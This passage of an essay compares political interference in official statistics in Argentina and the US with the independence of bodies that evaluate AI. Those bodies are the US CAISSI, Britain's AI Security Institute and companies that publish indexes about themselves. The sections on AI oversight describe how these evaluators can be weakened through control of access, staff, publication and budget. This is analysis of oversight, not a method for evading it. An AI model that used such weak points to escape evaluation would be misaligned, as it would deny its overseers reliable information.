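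In 2013 the government tried to control actual prices by freezing those of a large group of products. Inflation fell significantly, but households' inflation expectations did not. Cavallo and colleagues surveyed shoppers outside a large supermarket chain and found that they did not notice the difference between goods with frozen prices and other goods.

### Repair and prosecution

Argentina's first attempt to repair its inflation index failed because the government that had manipulated it still controlled the statistics institute. In January 2014, a year after the International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured the country for its statistics, the government introduced a new index. It matched private estimates at first but diverged from them again within a few months.

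Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015. Jorge Todesca, the new head of INDEC, compared the agency to "scorched earth" and suspended the price index. Bevacqua returned as technical director and said a new index would take eight months, but she lost her job again in February 2016. The suspension left the country without an official inflation rate for a time, but Todesca could hardly have kept publishing one he did not believe.

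The criminal case began with a complaint in February 2007 and reached a verdict on 7 August 2024, when a federal court convicted Moreno and Paglieri of abuse of authority and of destroying public records. According to La Nación's *Un fallo judicial benefició a Guillermo Moreno*, the conviction concerned price data from the second half of 2007. Both received three-year suspended sentences and six-year bans from public office. The court acquitted two other defendants. An appeals court upheld the convictions in May 2025.

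The convictions are now in doubt because the verdict may have come too late. Defense lawyers argued that the courts had four years to reach a verdict after the summons to trial in May 2019, but took more than five. Argentine law suspends this limit while any defendant holds public office, and one of those acquitted, Marcela Filia, still had a contract with INDEC. On 1 July 2026 a differently composed appeals panel ruled, by two votes to one, that holding office suspends the limit only if the job allowed the person to obstruct the case. When the trial court acquitted Filia, it said it had not established what her job was.

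The panel ordered the trial court to reconsider the time limit, but did not acquit Moreno and Paglieri or declare the case expired. In September it refused to let the prosecutor, Mario Villar, take the matter to the Supreme Court, according to La Nación's *Mandan a un tribunal oral a revisar si corresponde anular la condena* (2026). Villar then complained directly to the Supreme Court, as Infobae's *Caso INDEC* (2026) reported on 25 September. The convictions could still be overturned without any court finding the two innocent.

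Greek prosecutors began investigating Georgiou within a year of his corrected figure, and a court convicted him within seven years. Argentina took more than seventeen years to convict anyone for false figures. An official deciding whether to obey an order to falsify statistics would have little reason to fear a punishment that comes so late.

### The update postponed in 2026

Marco Lavagna became head of INDEC in December 2019 and kept the post when Javier Milei became president four years later. Moreno had fined Lavagna's consulting firm for publishing price estimates that contradicted the official ones. Milei had promised to "exterminate inflation", and its fall from 211.4 percent in 2023 to 31.5 percent in 2025 was his government's main achievement.

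The index still used weights from a 2004–05 household survey. Its basket included fax machines, telegrams and video rentals but no streaming services, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Government denies interference after INDEC chief's departure* (2026). INDEC announced in October 2025 that it would switch to weights from a 2017–18 survey, starting with the figures for January 2026, due on 10 February. The agency's price statisticians had recommended the date.

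On 2 February Lavagna resigned without giving a reason. Hours later, Economy Minister Luis Caputo told a radio station that the new index would have to wait until the slowing of inflation was "totally consolidated" (translated in Buenos Aires Times, *Argentina shelves inflation revamp after statistics chief quits*, 2026). Caputo gave no new date. He said Lavagna had left because Lavagna wanted to go ahead with the index, and announced that INDEC's technical director, Pedro Lines, would replace him.

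The new weights raised the share of public services, such as electricity, gas and water, from 9.4 to 14.5 percent. Rent also counted for more and food for less. Public service prices were rising quickly because the government was withdrawing subsidies, so the new index was likely to show higher inflation than the old one. The government's 2026 budget assumed inflation of 10.1 percent, while private forecasters already expected about twice that, according to MercoPress' *Argentina's stats chief quits as Milei's government freezes inflation index overhaul* (2026).

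Caputo denied that there was anything to hide and called Lavagna's departure friendly. He argued that the change would make little difference, and that people could attribute any later fall in inflation to the new method instead of the economy. This concern is reasonable in principle, since a change of method makes figures harder to compare, but INDEC could have addressed it by publishing both versions for a year. The concern is also odd because analysts expected the new index to show higher inflation. If the difference was as small as Caputo said, there was little reason to miss a date that INDEC had already announced.

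Critics thought the motive was political. Raúl Llaneza, a union representative at INDEC, said everything had been ready and the minister's justification lacked technical rigor, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina's INDEC head steps down amid controversy over new inflation index*. The Center of Argentine Political Economy, a research group, estimated that inflation since December 2023 would have been 11 percent higher with the new weights. But the update was already late before Caputo stepped in. Argentina had promised the IMF a new index by December 2025, and Lavagna's critics had accused him of holding it back until after the 2025 midterm elections.

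The Herald also reported a dispute over tourism figures, which showed how much money Argentines were spending abroad while the peso was strong. A government source accused Lavagna of miscalculating the figures, and the Tourism Secretariat stopped paying INDEC to produce the report. Cutting funding for a single unwelcome statistic suggests interference, though the Secretariat could have honestly doubted the method.

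Opposition members of the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación (2026), the lower house of Congress, asked the government whether the president and the minister would now decide when the index changed. They cited a November 2025 resolution that committed INDEC to making decisions independently and on strictly professional grounds. They also asked how Caputo could have said beforehand that January's inflation would be around 2.5 percent, since the resolution forbids anyone who sees a figure early from revealing it.

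The published figure was 2.9 percent, so Caputo was probably guessing. It was also higher than most private forecasts. In *Argentina's 5 straight months of surging inflation undercount the severity, economists say* (Debre, 2026), the political consultant Sergio Berensztein said that a figure this high could hardly be the product of manipulation. He did not expect officials to repeat past practices, but thought the public had every right to distrust them. The country's main share index had fallen several percent the week before.

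### What has happened since February

By mid-November 2026 INDEC was still using the old weights. In August its workers said 184 days had passed since the government blocked the update, according to El Ancasti's *Trabajadores del INDEC cuestionan al Gobierno por frenar el nuevo cálculo*.

The old index has shown only slightly lower inflation than the new one would have. Monthly inflation on the official index peaked at 3.4 percent in March and fell to 1.7 percent in August, according to Grupo La Provincia's *La inflación de septiembre marcó 1,9%* (2026), and then rose to 2.2 percent in October. The consultancy Equilibra calculated 2.4 percent for that month with the new weights, according to Infobae's *A cuánto habría llegado la inflación de octubre con el nuevo índice* (2026). From January to October, prices rose by 26.3 percent on the official index and by 28.1 percent on Equilibra's.

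By a rough calculation, the greater weight on public services explains all of October's gap between 2.2 and 2.4 percent. The new weights give these services another 5.1 percent of the basket. Electricity and gas prices rose by 6.4 percent that month, 4.2 points more than the average price. Moving 5.1 percent of the basket from average goods to these services therefore adds 0.051 × 4.2, or about 0.2 points.

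The differences are small but affect payments. A monthly pension of 300,000 pesos at the end of 2025 would have reached 378,900 by October if it had followed the official index. With the new weights, it would have reached 384,300, or 1.4 percent more.

The economist Santiago Casas warned in Perfil's *La inflación de octubre fue del 2,2%, pero con la nueva medición* (2026) that the official index does not systematically understate inflation, because in some months the new weights would give a lower figure. Over a longer period, however, the official index has shown less inflation than the new method would, which favors the government. El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado* reports that the consultancy Qualy estimated in August that prices had risen by 344.3 percent since December 2023 under the new method, 15.5 points more than the official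 figure. Because prices had more than quadrupled, that difference amounts to a price level only 3.6 percent higher.

Caputo's condition for the change is now further from being met. Annual inflation was 33.1 percent in October, up from 31.5 percent at the end of 2025. The economist José María Donati told Perfil's *RDEco* that he expects the update to come under the next government. By then the 2017–18 survey will be about ten years old, and he pointed out that international guidance recommends a revision every five years. He knew of no other country that had postponed an update to help bring down inflation expectations.

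### False prices and old weights

The main difference between the two episodes is how much outsiders could check. In 2026 Equilibra could apply the new weights to INDEC's published price changes and show how much the result changed. After 2007 INDEC withheld much of the detail and altered results, so outsiders could check the index only by collecting prices themselves. The gap between independent and official prices was also much larger then, growing by about 11 percent a year between 2007 and 2011, compared with Qualy's figure of 3.6 percent in total since December 2023.

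By Caputo's own account, the postponement was interference, even if he expected the new weights to change almost nothing. Statistical offices often keep outdated indexes because they lack money or staff, which is not interference, but INDEC had finished the new index and announced its date. Caputo said he overruled it because of how people would interpret a fall in inflation, which has nothing to do with accuracy. INDEC's resolution on independence did not stop him, and a rule that an institute writes for itself is unlikely to bind a minister.

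His condition also means that the longer inflation stays high, the longer INDEC must use the index that has recently shown lower inflation.

The example monitor would face this pressure more often than a price office, because software changes faster than shopping habits. Suppose the welfare department installs a program that summarizes each file and drafts the reasons for the decision. Officials spend as long on each case as before, but they now read the summary instead of the evidence. The monitor's staff prepare a stricter count, which would lower the share of properly examined decisions from 35 to 20 percent, and the department asks them to wait until every office has the new program. If they agree, the monitor will keep publishing 35 percent from accurate logs, although in many of those cases officials no longer see the evidence.

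## United States: the dismissal of the labor statistics commissioner

In August 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) over job figures that nobody has shown to be false. The bureau, part of the Department of Labor, publishes the country's main figures on jobs, unemployment and prices. It had just reported weak hiring for July and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump said the numbers were rigged. His complaint was largely about the revision, so judging it requires knowing how the bureau estimates jobs and why its estimates change.

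### How the bureau counts jobs

Each month the bureau asks about 121,000 businesses and government agencies how many people were on their payroll in the pay period that included the 12th. Employers have 10 to 16 days to answer before the bureau calculates a first estimate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress. The bureau uses data only from employers that have reported two months in a row and applies their growth rate to the whole workforce. The survey misses firms that have just opened or closed, so the bureau uses a model to account for them. It also removes regular seasonal swings, such as ski resorts hiring for the winter.

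The bureau usually publishes its first estimate of a month's jobs on the first Friday of the next month, and two more follow at monthly intervals. In 2024, an average of 60.4 percent of participating employers answered in time for the first estimate, 89 percent for the second and 90.9 percent for the third. Late answers can change the estimate, and so can the seasonal adjustment, which the bureau recalculates each time.

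Because the workforce is so large, a tiny difference in the growth rate amounts to many jobs. Suppose total employment is 159 million, and employers that respond on time report growth of 0.09 percent, or 143,000 new jobs. If late responses lower that to 0.03 percent, or 48,000 jobs, the estimate of new jobs falls by 95,000, but the estimate of total employment falls by only 0.06 percent.

Once a year the bureau also adjusts its survey estimates to match state unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly all employees but arrive months later. Statisticians call this a benchmark revision.

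### The revision of May and June 2025

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' report of 1 August, *The Employment Situation* (2025), lowered its estimates of job growth from 144,000 to 19,000 for May and from 147,000 to 14,000 for June. The bureau called these revisions "larger than normal". Each was about two and a half times the average revision since 2003, which the Congressional Research Service puts at 51,000.

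Total payroll employment was about 158.5 million, so the bureau had miscounted by 0.16 percent, or about one job in 600. But few people watch the total, and the reported growth for the two months fell from 291,000 jobs to 33,000, a drop of 89 percent. Both percentages are accurate, and they explain why statisticians could regard the revision as routine while a president could present it as a scandal.

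Even the first estimates for May and June were barely distinguishable from no growth. At the time, the bureau considered a monthly change statistically significant only if it reached about 136,000 jobs, and both estimates were just above that.

Nearly half of the revision came from government employers, mostly in state and local education, which often report late. The rest came from private firms and the seasonal adjustment. In *BLS revisions to payroll data are concerning*, an analysis for the Upjohn Institute, a labor research organization, Horrigan pointed out that economists took the revisions as a sign of a significantly weakening labor market.

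### A year without a confirmed commissioner

The bureau published its report at 8:30 a.m. News that Trump had dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, spread from about 2:30 that afternoon, according to the American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage of Firing of BLS Commissioner McEntarfer*. Joe Biden had nominated her, and the Senate had confirmed her in 2024. Trump wrote on social media that she had "faked the Jobs Numbers" before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris, and that the new figures were "RIGGED" to make Republicans and himself look bad. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026), a study of what the dismissal cost, quotes both posts.

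William Wiatrowski, the longtime deputy commissioner, took over as acting head. Trump's first nominee was E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had criticized the bureau and wanted it to publish jobs data quarterly instead of monthly. Several Republican senators refused to meet him, and the White House withdrew his nomination, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* (2026).

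By early February 2026 Trump had chosen Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had worked on price measurement at the bureau since 2015 and was on loan to the White House's Council of Economic Advisers. Trump formally nominated him on 11 May, and he took office on 11 August, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Brett Matsumoto, Commissioner* (2026). The bureau had been without a confirmed commissioner for a year and ten days.

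At his Senate hearing on 10 June, Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that the bureau would announce it beforehand along with the supporting research (Matsumoto 2026, *Opening Statement of Brett Matsumoto*). The Senate confirmed him on 7 August by 51 votes to 47, in a single vote that also covered dozens of other nominees (Mutikani 2026, Reuters), so the narrow margin is weak evidence of what senators thought of him.

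The vote went ahead even though the bureau had that morning published the largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. In October, after a report of only 29,000 new jobs for September, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett called the result "just about as expected", according to Asianet Newsable's *Hassett Says Longer Term Rates May Have Some Upside*. The bureau later raised that figure to 60,000. On 4 December it reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, and it lowered the September and October figures by a combined 78,000, according to the Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026).

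### The White House's case

On the day of the dismissal, the White House published *BLS Has Lengthy History of Inaccuracies, Incompetence* (2025), which argued that the bureau kept issuing optimistic figures and quietly lowering them later. Besides the revision of 258,000 jobs, the White House cited a benchmark revision of 818,000 jobs for the year to March 2024, the second largest on record. It also quoted a calculation that, with monthly revisions included, the bureau had overstated job growth in that year by 1.18 million, or 36 percent of the jobs first reported.

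Such errors matter even if they are unintentional. The White House argued that the inflated first figures for May and June had let the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, keep interest rates too high. Whether or not lower rates would have been right, the Fed uses these figures, and for two months they showed a much healthier labor market than the revised ones did.

The White House also listed lapses unrelated to estimation. News reports in March 2024 revealed that a BLS economist had shared nonpublic information with Wall Street firms. In May the bureau accidentally loaded inflation data onto its website half an hour early. In August a technical fault delayed the benchmark revision by about half an hour, and staff gave the numbers by phone to some financial firms while the public was still waiting. The bureau promises to give everyone the same figures at the same time, but it had failed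 to do so three times in one year, and Congress was right to ask why.

The most serious complaint is about falling participation in the survey. Republican staff of Congress's Joint Economic Committee found that the response rate for the first estimate has fallen continuously since the pandemic began, so the bureau has to fill in more missing data. The share of selected employers that took part in the survey also fell, from about 58 percent before 2020 to 43 percent in 2024.

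Experts disagree about whether falling response rates explain the revisions. The Congressional Research Service says they do not, because monthly revisions come from employers that take part but answer late. Matsumoto told the Senate that falling response rates may already be affecting revisions. Both can be right, because employers that never answer cannot cause monthly revisions, but employers that have started answering late can. Employers that never answer are more likely to affect the benchmark revision, when the bureau finds out how much they differed from those that answered.

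In September 2025 the bureau announced a preliminary benchmark revision of 911,000 jobs for the year to March 2025, the largest on record. In a White House statement (2025), Trump's press secretary said the revision proved that "the BLS is broken" and that Biden's economy had been a disaster, though the second claim relied on the bureau's revised figure being correct.

### Evidence against manipulation

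The commissioner could not easily fake the jobs figure. She has no role in producing it and sees it only shortly before release, according to the American Statistical Association's *Statements Supporting Objective Official Statistics* (2025). To rig it, she would have needed help from the career staff who calculate it, and none of them has reported being asked. Argentina's statisticians, by contrast, protested within weeks of the takeover of their institute.

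The dates also contradict the charge. The bureau announced the 818,000 revision on 21 August 2024, eleven weeks before the election. A commissioner who wanted to help Harris would hardly have published the worst correction in 15 years during the campaign. At least nine of the twelve months it corrected were in 2023, before McEntarfer took office. The final revision, published early in 2025, was smaller, at 598,000 jobs (Baker, 2026, *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers*), but the White House was still citing the preliminary number in August 2025.

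The revisions also undercut the charge that she tried to make Trump look bad. If someone had lowered the numbers to embarrass the president, later data should have raised them. Instead, the bureau's first estimates for two months in 2025 had overstated job growth by a combined 258,000. After her dismissal, the bureau lowered the June figure again, to a loss of 13,000 jobs, according to USAFacts' *Ask an Analyst*. Job growth for 2025 averaged fewer than 10,000 a month.

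Over a longer period, monthly revisions have no clear political direction. Since 2003 they have raised the first estimate by an average of 9,000 jobs. The largest upward revisions added 437,000 and 389,000 jobs to the first estimates for November and December 2021, when Biden was president. The benchmark revisions are a better basis for suspicion because they were large and negative two years running, but the preliminary one for the year to March 2026 was only 79,000. A modeling error during an unusual period fits that record about as well as any political explanation, without requiring a conspiracy.

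Matsumoto's testimony is the most telling, because he needed the support of Trump, who had made the accusation. Asked whether he had ever believed the bureau was faking its data, he said there were technical reasons for the larger revisions, "but no, I did not", according to the Miami Herald's *Trump nominee to head Bureau of Labor Statistics does not believe data* (2026). He declined to comment on what Trump had said.

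Former commissioners from both parties' administrations rejected the charge. William Beach, who held the post in Trump's first term, called the complaints "totally groundless", The Washington Times (2025) reported. Erica Groshen, commissioner from 2013 to 2017, welcomed Matsumoto in 2026 as someone who knew the bureau from inside and had no history of political publications. In July 2026 McEntarfer said that people and businesses had become harder to reach and that the budget for reaching them was shrinking, according to Mint's *US jobs report* (2026). None of the three could inspect the files when they spoke, and all have some loyalty to the institution, so their statements are weaker evidence than the dates and the later data.

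The dismissal did not visibly change what the bureau published. The bureau still reported job losses in some months of 2025 and 2026, and a jump in inflation during the war with Iran. Aaron Sojourner, a labor economist who served on the Council of Economic Advisers, told Bloomberg Tax that political influence over the numbers was a legitimate concern but not yet a reality.

### Losses of staff, money and data

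The bureau has also shrunk, mostly for reasons other than the dismissal. Its budget has been nearly flat for over a decade, under presidents of both parties, and has fallen by well over 20 percent since 2010 after inflation. The administration had proposed further cuts before August 2025, according to The Dispatch's *Trump's Love-Hate Relationship With Labor Statistics* (2025), and Congress resisted them. By then, the administration had also disbanded the outside boards that advised the bureau on its methods.

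Staff left mainly because the administration was shrinking the whole federal workforce through layoffs, buyouts and early retirement. The bureau has lost at least a fifth of its employees since 2024. In February 2026, 13 of the 35 leadership positions listed on its website were vacant, and a hiring freeze kept it from filling them. Groshen said economists with doctorates were collecting data, which is normally a job for field staff. The bureau has since begun to hire, though mostly at entry level.

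The bureau also lacked the resources to maintain some of its statistics, so it reduced the sample of prices behind the consumer price index and ended about 350 indexes of the prices that producers receive. Then a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 stopped data collection. The bureau could not publish an unemployment rate for October, the first it had ever missed, or monthly inflation rates for October and November. A year later, the missing data still prevented comparisons with October 2025, according to IndustryWeek's *October Jobs Report* (2026).

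These losses look like decline, since they came from measures that affected much of the government rather than targeting an unwelcome series. In Argentina, by contrast, the tourism ministry stopped paying for one disputed report. The dismissal led to the long vacancy at the top and probably to some departures, but no source distinguishes those departures from the ones due to buyouts.

Falling survey response rates still help anyone who wants to discredit the bureau, since fewer answers mean larger errors for a president to point to. The larger errors can take time to appear, though. The Mint column blames budget cuts for wider margins of error, but the margin it gives for the monthly jobs figure, 122,000 at 90 percent confidence, is lower than the 136,000 the bureau gave in August 2025.

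### An estimate of the cost

Bloom, Groshen, Duncan Hobbs and Michael Strain tried to estimate the economic cost of the lost trust. They used an index of economic policy uncertainty, which measures the share of each day's newspaper articles that contain related terms. The index averaged 251.2 from 25 to 31 July 2025 and 378.0 from 1 to 7 August, a rise of about half.

Bloom and colleagues attributed only part of the rise to the dismissal because other news broke in the same days. Using the bureau's jobs reports since 1985, they estimated how much the index usually moves when a revision is large. For a revision of 258,000, the estimate was 8.4 points, which left 118.4 points of the rise. They then searched Google News for articles from that week that mentioned "uncertainty". Of the 253 they found, 47 also mentioned McEntarfer or the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so they attributed 18.6 percent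 of the remaining rise, or 22.0 points, to the dismissal.

To turn points into dollars, they relied on earlier work in which a 90-point rise lasting a month went with a 1.1 percent fall in industrial production. They applied that percentage to the whole of GDP, $31,098 billion a year, and scaled it down from a month to a week:

22.0 / 90 × 1.1% × 12/52 × $31,098 billion = $19.3 billion

The study rounds this to about $20 billion, compares it with the bureau's 2025 budget of $704 million, and concludes that trust in the bureau is worth about $25 for every dollar spent on it. The rounded figures give 28, and the unrounded ones give 27.4. The paper shows no further calculation, so the 25 is probably 27.4 rounded to the nearest five.

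The jobs report itself is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. It had been public for six hours before news of McEntarfer's dismissal spread, so articles written that morning could not have been about the dismissal. The correction of 8.4 points is based on the size of a revision but not its direction, which treats good and bad surprises as equally worrying, and it leaves out the weak July figure. The search for "Bureau of Labor Statistics" would also pick up ordinary articles about poor hiring, which the study would then count toward the dismissal.

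Adriana Kugler, a governor of the Federal Reserve, announced her resignation an hour after the news of the dismissal. The study accounts for her resignation better, because articles only about that would not count toward the 18.6 percent. Articles only about trade policy, another source of uncertainty that week, would not count either.

The result depends heavily on such choices. The study itself reports the losses for a rise that lasts a month and for a method that splits the whole increase between McEntarfer and Kugler. The other two alternatives in the table use its formula with different inputs.

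| Assumption | Points credited to the dismissal | Lost output | Loss per dollar of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study's baseline | 22.0 | $19.3 billion | $27 |
| Half of the 47 articles were only about the jobs report | 11.0 | $9.6 billion | $14 |
| Output falls by 0.35 percent, as employment did in the earlier work, instead of 1.1 | 22.0 | $6.1 billion | $9 |
| Uncertainty stays high for a month | 22.0 | $83.6 billion | $119 |
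| Only Kugler's resignation competes with the dismissal | 83.4 | $73.2 billion | $104 |

The revision was the 28th largest of the 482 that the researchers examined, but the rise in uncertainty that week was the fifth largest. This is some evidence that something other than the size of the revision was worrying people, and the dismissal was on the front pages for days.

Groshen, one of the four authors, used to run the bureau, Bloom helped create the uncertainty index, and McEntarfer commented on the paper. These connections are no reason to reject the estimate, since the paper includes its inputs and anyone can repeat the calculation. However, Bloom and colleagues state on the first page that the working paper had not been peer reviewed. The dismissal probably cost the economy billions of dollars. The figure of $25 per dollar is much weaker because it divides the cost of one event by a year's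 budget. It does not mean that another dollar for the bureau would produce $25.

### Interference that changes no figure

Trump's accusation was interference, even though every number stayed as the statisticians had calculated it, because he set out to discredit a finding without evidence that it was wrong. Argentines learned that official inflation ran about 10 points too low, and they could add the difference back. Americans who believe Trump can't make a similar correction, because he claims the bureau overstated its figures under Biden and understated them in 2025. Those who distrust Trump may now be suspicious of a strong jobs report under his own appointee. Accurate figures therefore become less useful to both groups.

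The dismissal also made it riskier for the head of a statistical agency to correct an estimate. McEntarfer lost her job on the day her bureau published a correction, and Georgiou's troubles in Greece also began with one. A later head who wants to avoid this risk can delay the first release until nearly all the survey responses are in, or publish less often, as Antoni proposed. Either change would make revisions smaller, but users would wait longer for news of a recession. It would also be hard to recognize as a result of interference, because there are respectable technical arguments for it.

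An AI monitor would also have to revise its figures. Suppose offices that handle 60 percent of benefit decisions send the example monitor their logs on time, and an official properly examined 35 percent of those cases. The other offices send their logs late because they are short of staff, and an official properly examined only 20 percent of their cases. The monitor would first publish 35 percent, then revise it to 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 20 = 29 percent. A minister could accuse the monitor of misleading the public with the first figure or doctoring the second. The accusation would be easier to answer if the monitor had published the expected size of its revisions beforehand and said which offices were missing.

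The US figures stayed intact because the commissioner Trump dismissed did not calculate them. The administration is now moving an estimated 50,000 federal employees into a category called Schedule Policy/Career, which unions say would make them easier to fire and replace with loyalists. Groshen told Reuters that she fears it will extend to the statistical agencies, where staff produce numbers that affect policy but do not make policy themselves. The staff who calculate the figures could then be dismissed as the commissioner was.

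## How today's AI monitors depend on those they report on

The bodies that now measure AI are younger and smaller than the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and easier to interfere with. Some belong to governments that also want the industry to grow. Others are research teams inside AI companies, or outside evaluators who can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. All are vulnerable at the same six points as a statistical office: source data, method, head, staff and budget, release, and reputation. Unlike at a statistical office, one company or minister often controls several of these points at once.

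### A US center that stopped publishing

A small unit in the US Commerce Department tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and security flaws. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would be "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government, according to NIST (2025), the standards institute that houses it. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That June the House Science Committee (2026) was still drafting a bill on its director, its funding and whether to make it a separate agency.

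The post of director changed hands twice in four months. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, then replaced him while he was still going through the hiring formalities. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official thanked him and said the department had decided to go in another direction. The Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realizing he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk.

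A past job at a company that the center tests is a fair reason to ask questions, just as Georgiou's past job at the IMF was in Greece. But the government was also in an open dispute with Anthropic. Gizmodo reported that the government had declared the company a supply chain risk because it would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Chris Fall, who got the job instead, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The head of NIST has been the center's acting director since.

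In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told the center to stop publishing its test results. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's account of that report. A week earlier Trump had signed an executive order that set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can attack computer systems. The order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the White House's head of science policy. Budd (2026) agreed with the administration's security aims but asked it to let the center publish "to the extent possible".

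There is a case for some secrecy, because attackers can learn which model to use from a detailed report on how well a model breaks into computers. But the executive order concerns cyber abilities, while the center appears to have stopped publishing any of its research. Officials were probably not just protecting American companies, because the order also ended a series of reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

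A monitor of dangerous AI abilities needs a rule about what to keep secret. Statistical offices rarely face this problem, since an inflation rate can't be used as a weapon. Even if the officials sincerely feared an attack, the order still counts as interference, because accuracy was not the reason for it. In this case, the people who made the decision also make AI policy.

In October, The Information reported that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the head of science policy, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the center six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

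Two former officials later said the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Critics fear the center will soften its findings to suit the tech industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. It needs the money, because its $10 million a year is about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets and a seventieth of the labor statistics bureau's budget. OpenAI, whose models the center might test, has asked policymakers to increase the center's funding.

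Some of the center's work still reaches the public through a company. In October the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the center, along with results for about 30 models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models often answered questions they had identified as potentially dangerous.

### The UK institute and its access to models

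Britain's AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, a column that praises it as a model for other countries. The institute started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In the institute's founding document, the UK government promised "publicly accountable evaluations" of AI systems.

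The AI Safety Institute called itself an independent evaluator, but it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests, and it said it would publish only a selection of its results (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Looking back on its first year, it said it could not release everything because results often contain sensitive material. It also said that it never endorses a model as safe.

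The institute is independent of the developers it tests, but not of the government. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology advertised for its director, offering a civil service pension and a salary of £100,000. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished that department. The UK government (2026) presented the change as a way to support economic growth. Responsibility for the institute passed to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The same reorganization created an AI Taskforce to find opportunities for growth.

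People also move between the institute and government roles in AI policy. Henry de Zoete, the director since August, had long advised the government on AI and helped to set up the institute (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). Jade Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025 while she was the institute's chief technology officer, and divided her time between the two jobs (Markson, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, 2025). She is now the institute's vice-chair and the security adviser to the AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

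This closeness has advantages, because ministers listen to people they know. On 29 November 2026 the institute wrote to Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The next day Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee and called for an international agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A statistical office's press release would rarely get such a response.

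But the letter came out because Burnham had asked the institute to publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The government website lists the prime minister's office as the letter's publisher (AI Security Institute, 2026). The warning supported a policy Burnham wanted to promote, and nobody knows yet how the institute would publish one that embarrassed him.

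The government can also change what the institute studies. In its early work, the institute gave an AI model descriptions of teenagers and asked for career advice. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 percent of the time if the parents were affluent and 13 percent of the time if they were less affluent. In 2025 the minister told Parliament, in a letter it has published, that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He wrote that other programs in his department dealt with those and that the institute should concentrate on the most serious risks.

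The minister explained this decision openly, and governments are entitled to decide which subjects a public body covers. Statisticians' professional independence wouldn't prevent such a decision, because it protects how they measure a subject but leaves the government to decide whether to have it measured. A minister could make the same kind of decision about a monitor of human influence just by calling its subject less urgent than security.

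The institute also depends on access that others can withdraw. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. In autumn 2026 there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In September the institute said that no organization outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

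Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said that with someone else's technology "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The government's new plans in October did not remove the problem. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, said they contained "no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

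### Measures that companies publish about themselves

Much of the evidence on how people use AI comes from the companies that sell it. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index, which sorts conversations with its model Claude by the kind of work and by whether users hand over a task or work on it with Claude. In another index, Anthropic estimates how much of its own AI research Claude carries out. Anthropic pays the researchers, holds the records, chooses the definitions and decides when to publish.

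Outsiders can reanalyze the summary data that Anthropic has released with the Economic Index, much as Equilibra applied new weights to Argentina's published price changes. But they cannot check whether Anthropic classified the underlying conversations correctly, because they can't read them, which is reasonable given users' privacy. The index of the company's own research is even harder to check, because doing so would require access to confidential work.

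It is also hard to guess whether a company would want such figures to be too high or too low. A high share of automated work impresses customers and investors, while a low one may calm legislators and workers. Argentines knew that their official inflation figures were too low, but readers of a company's index don't know whether to adjust its figures up or down.

A company can also mislead the public without publishing anything false. Suppose its economists write ten papers, six reporting good effects of AI and four reporting bad ones. The company publishes five of the favorable papers and one of the unfavorable ones. Every published paper is accurate, but 83 percent of them report good effects, compared with 60 percent of all the papers written.

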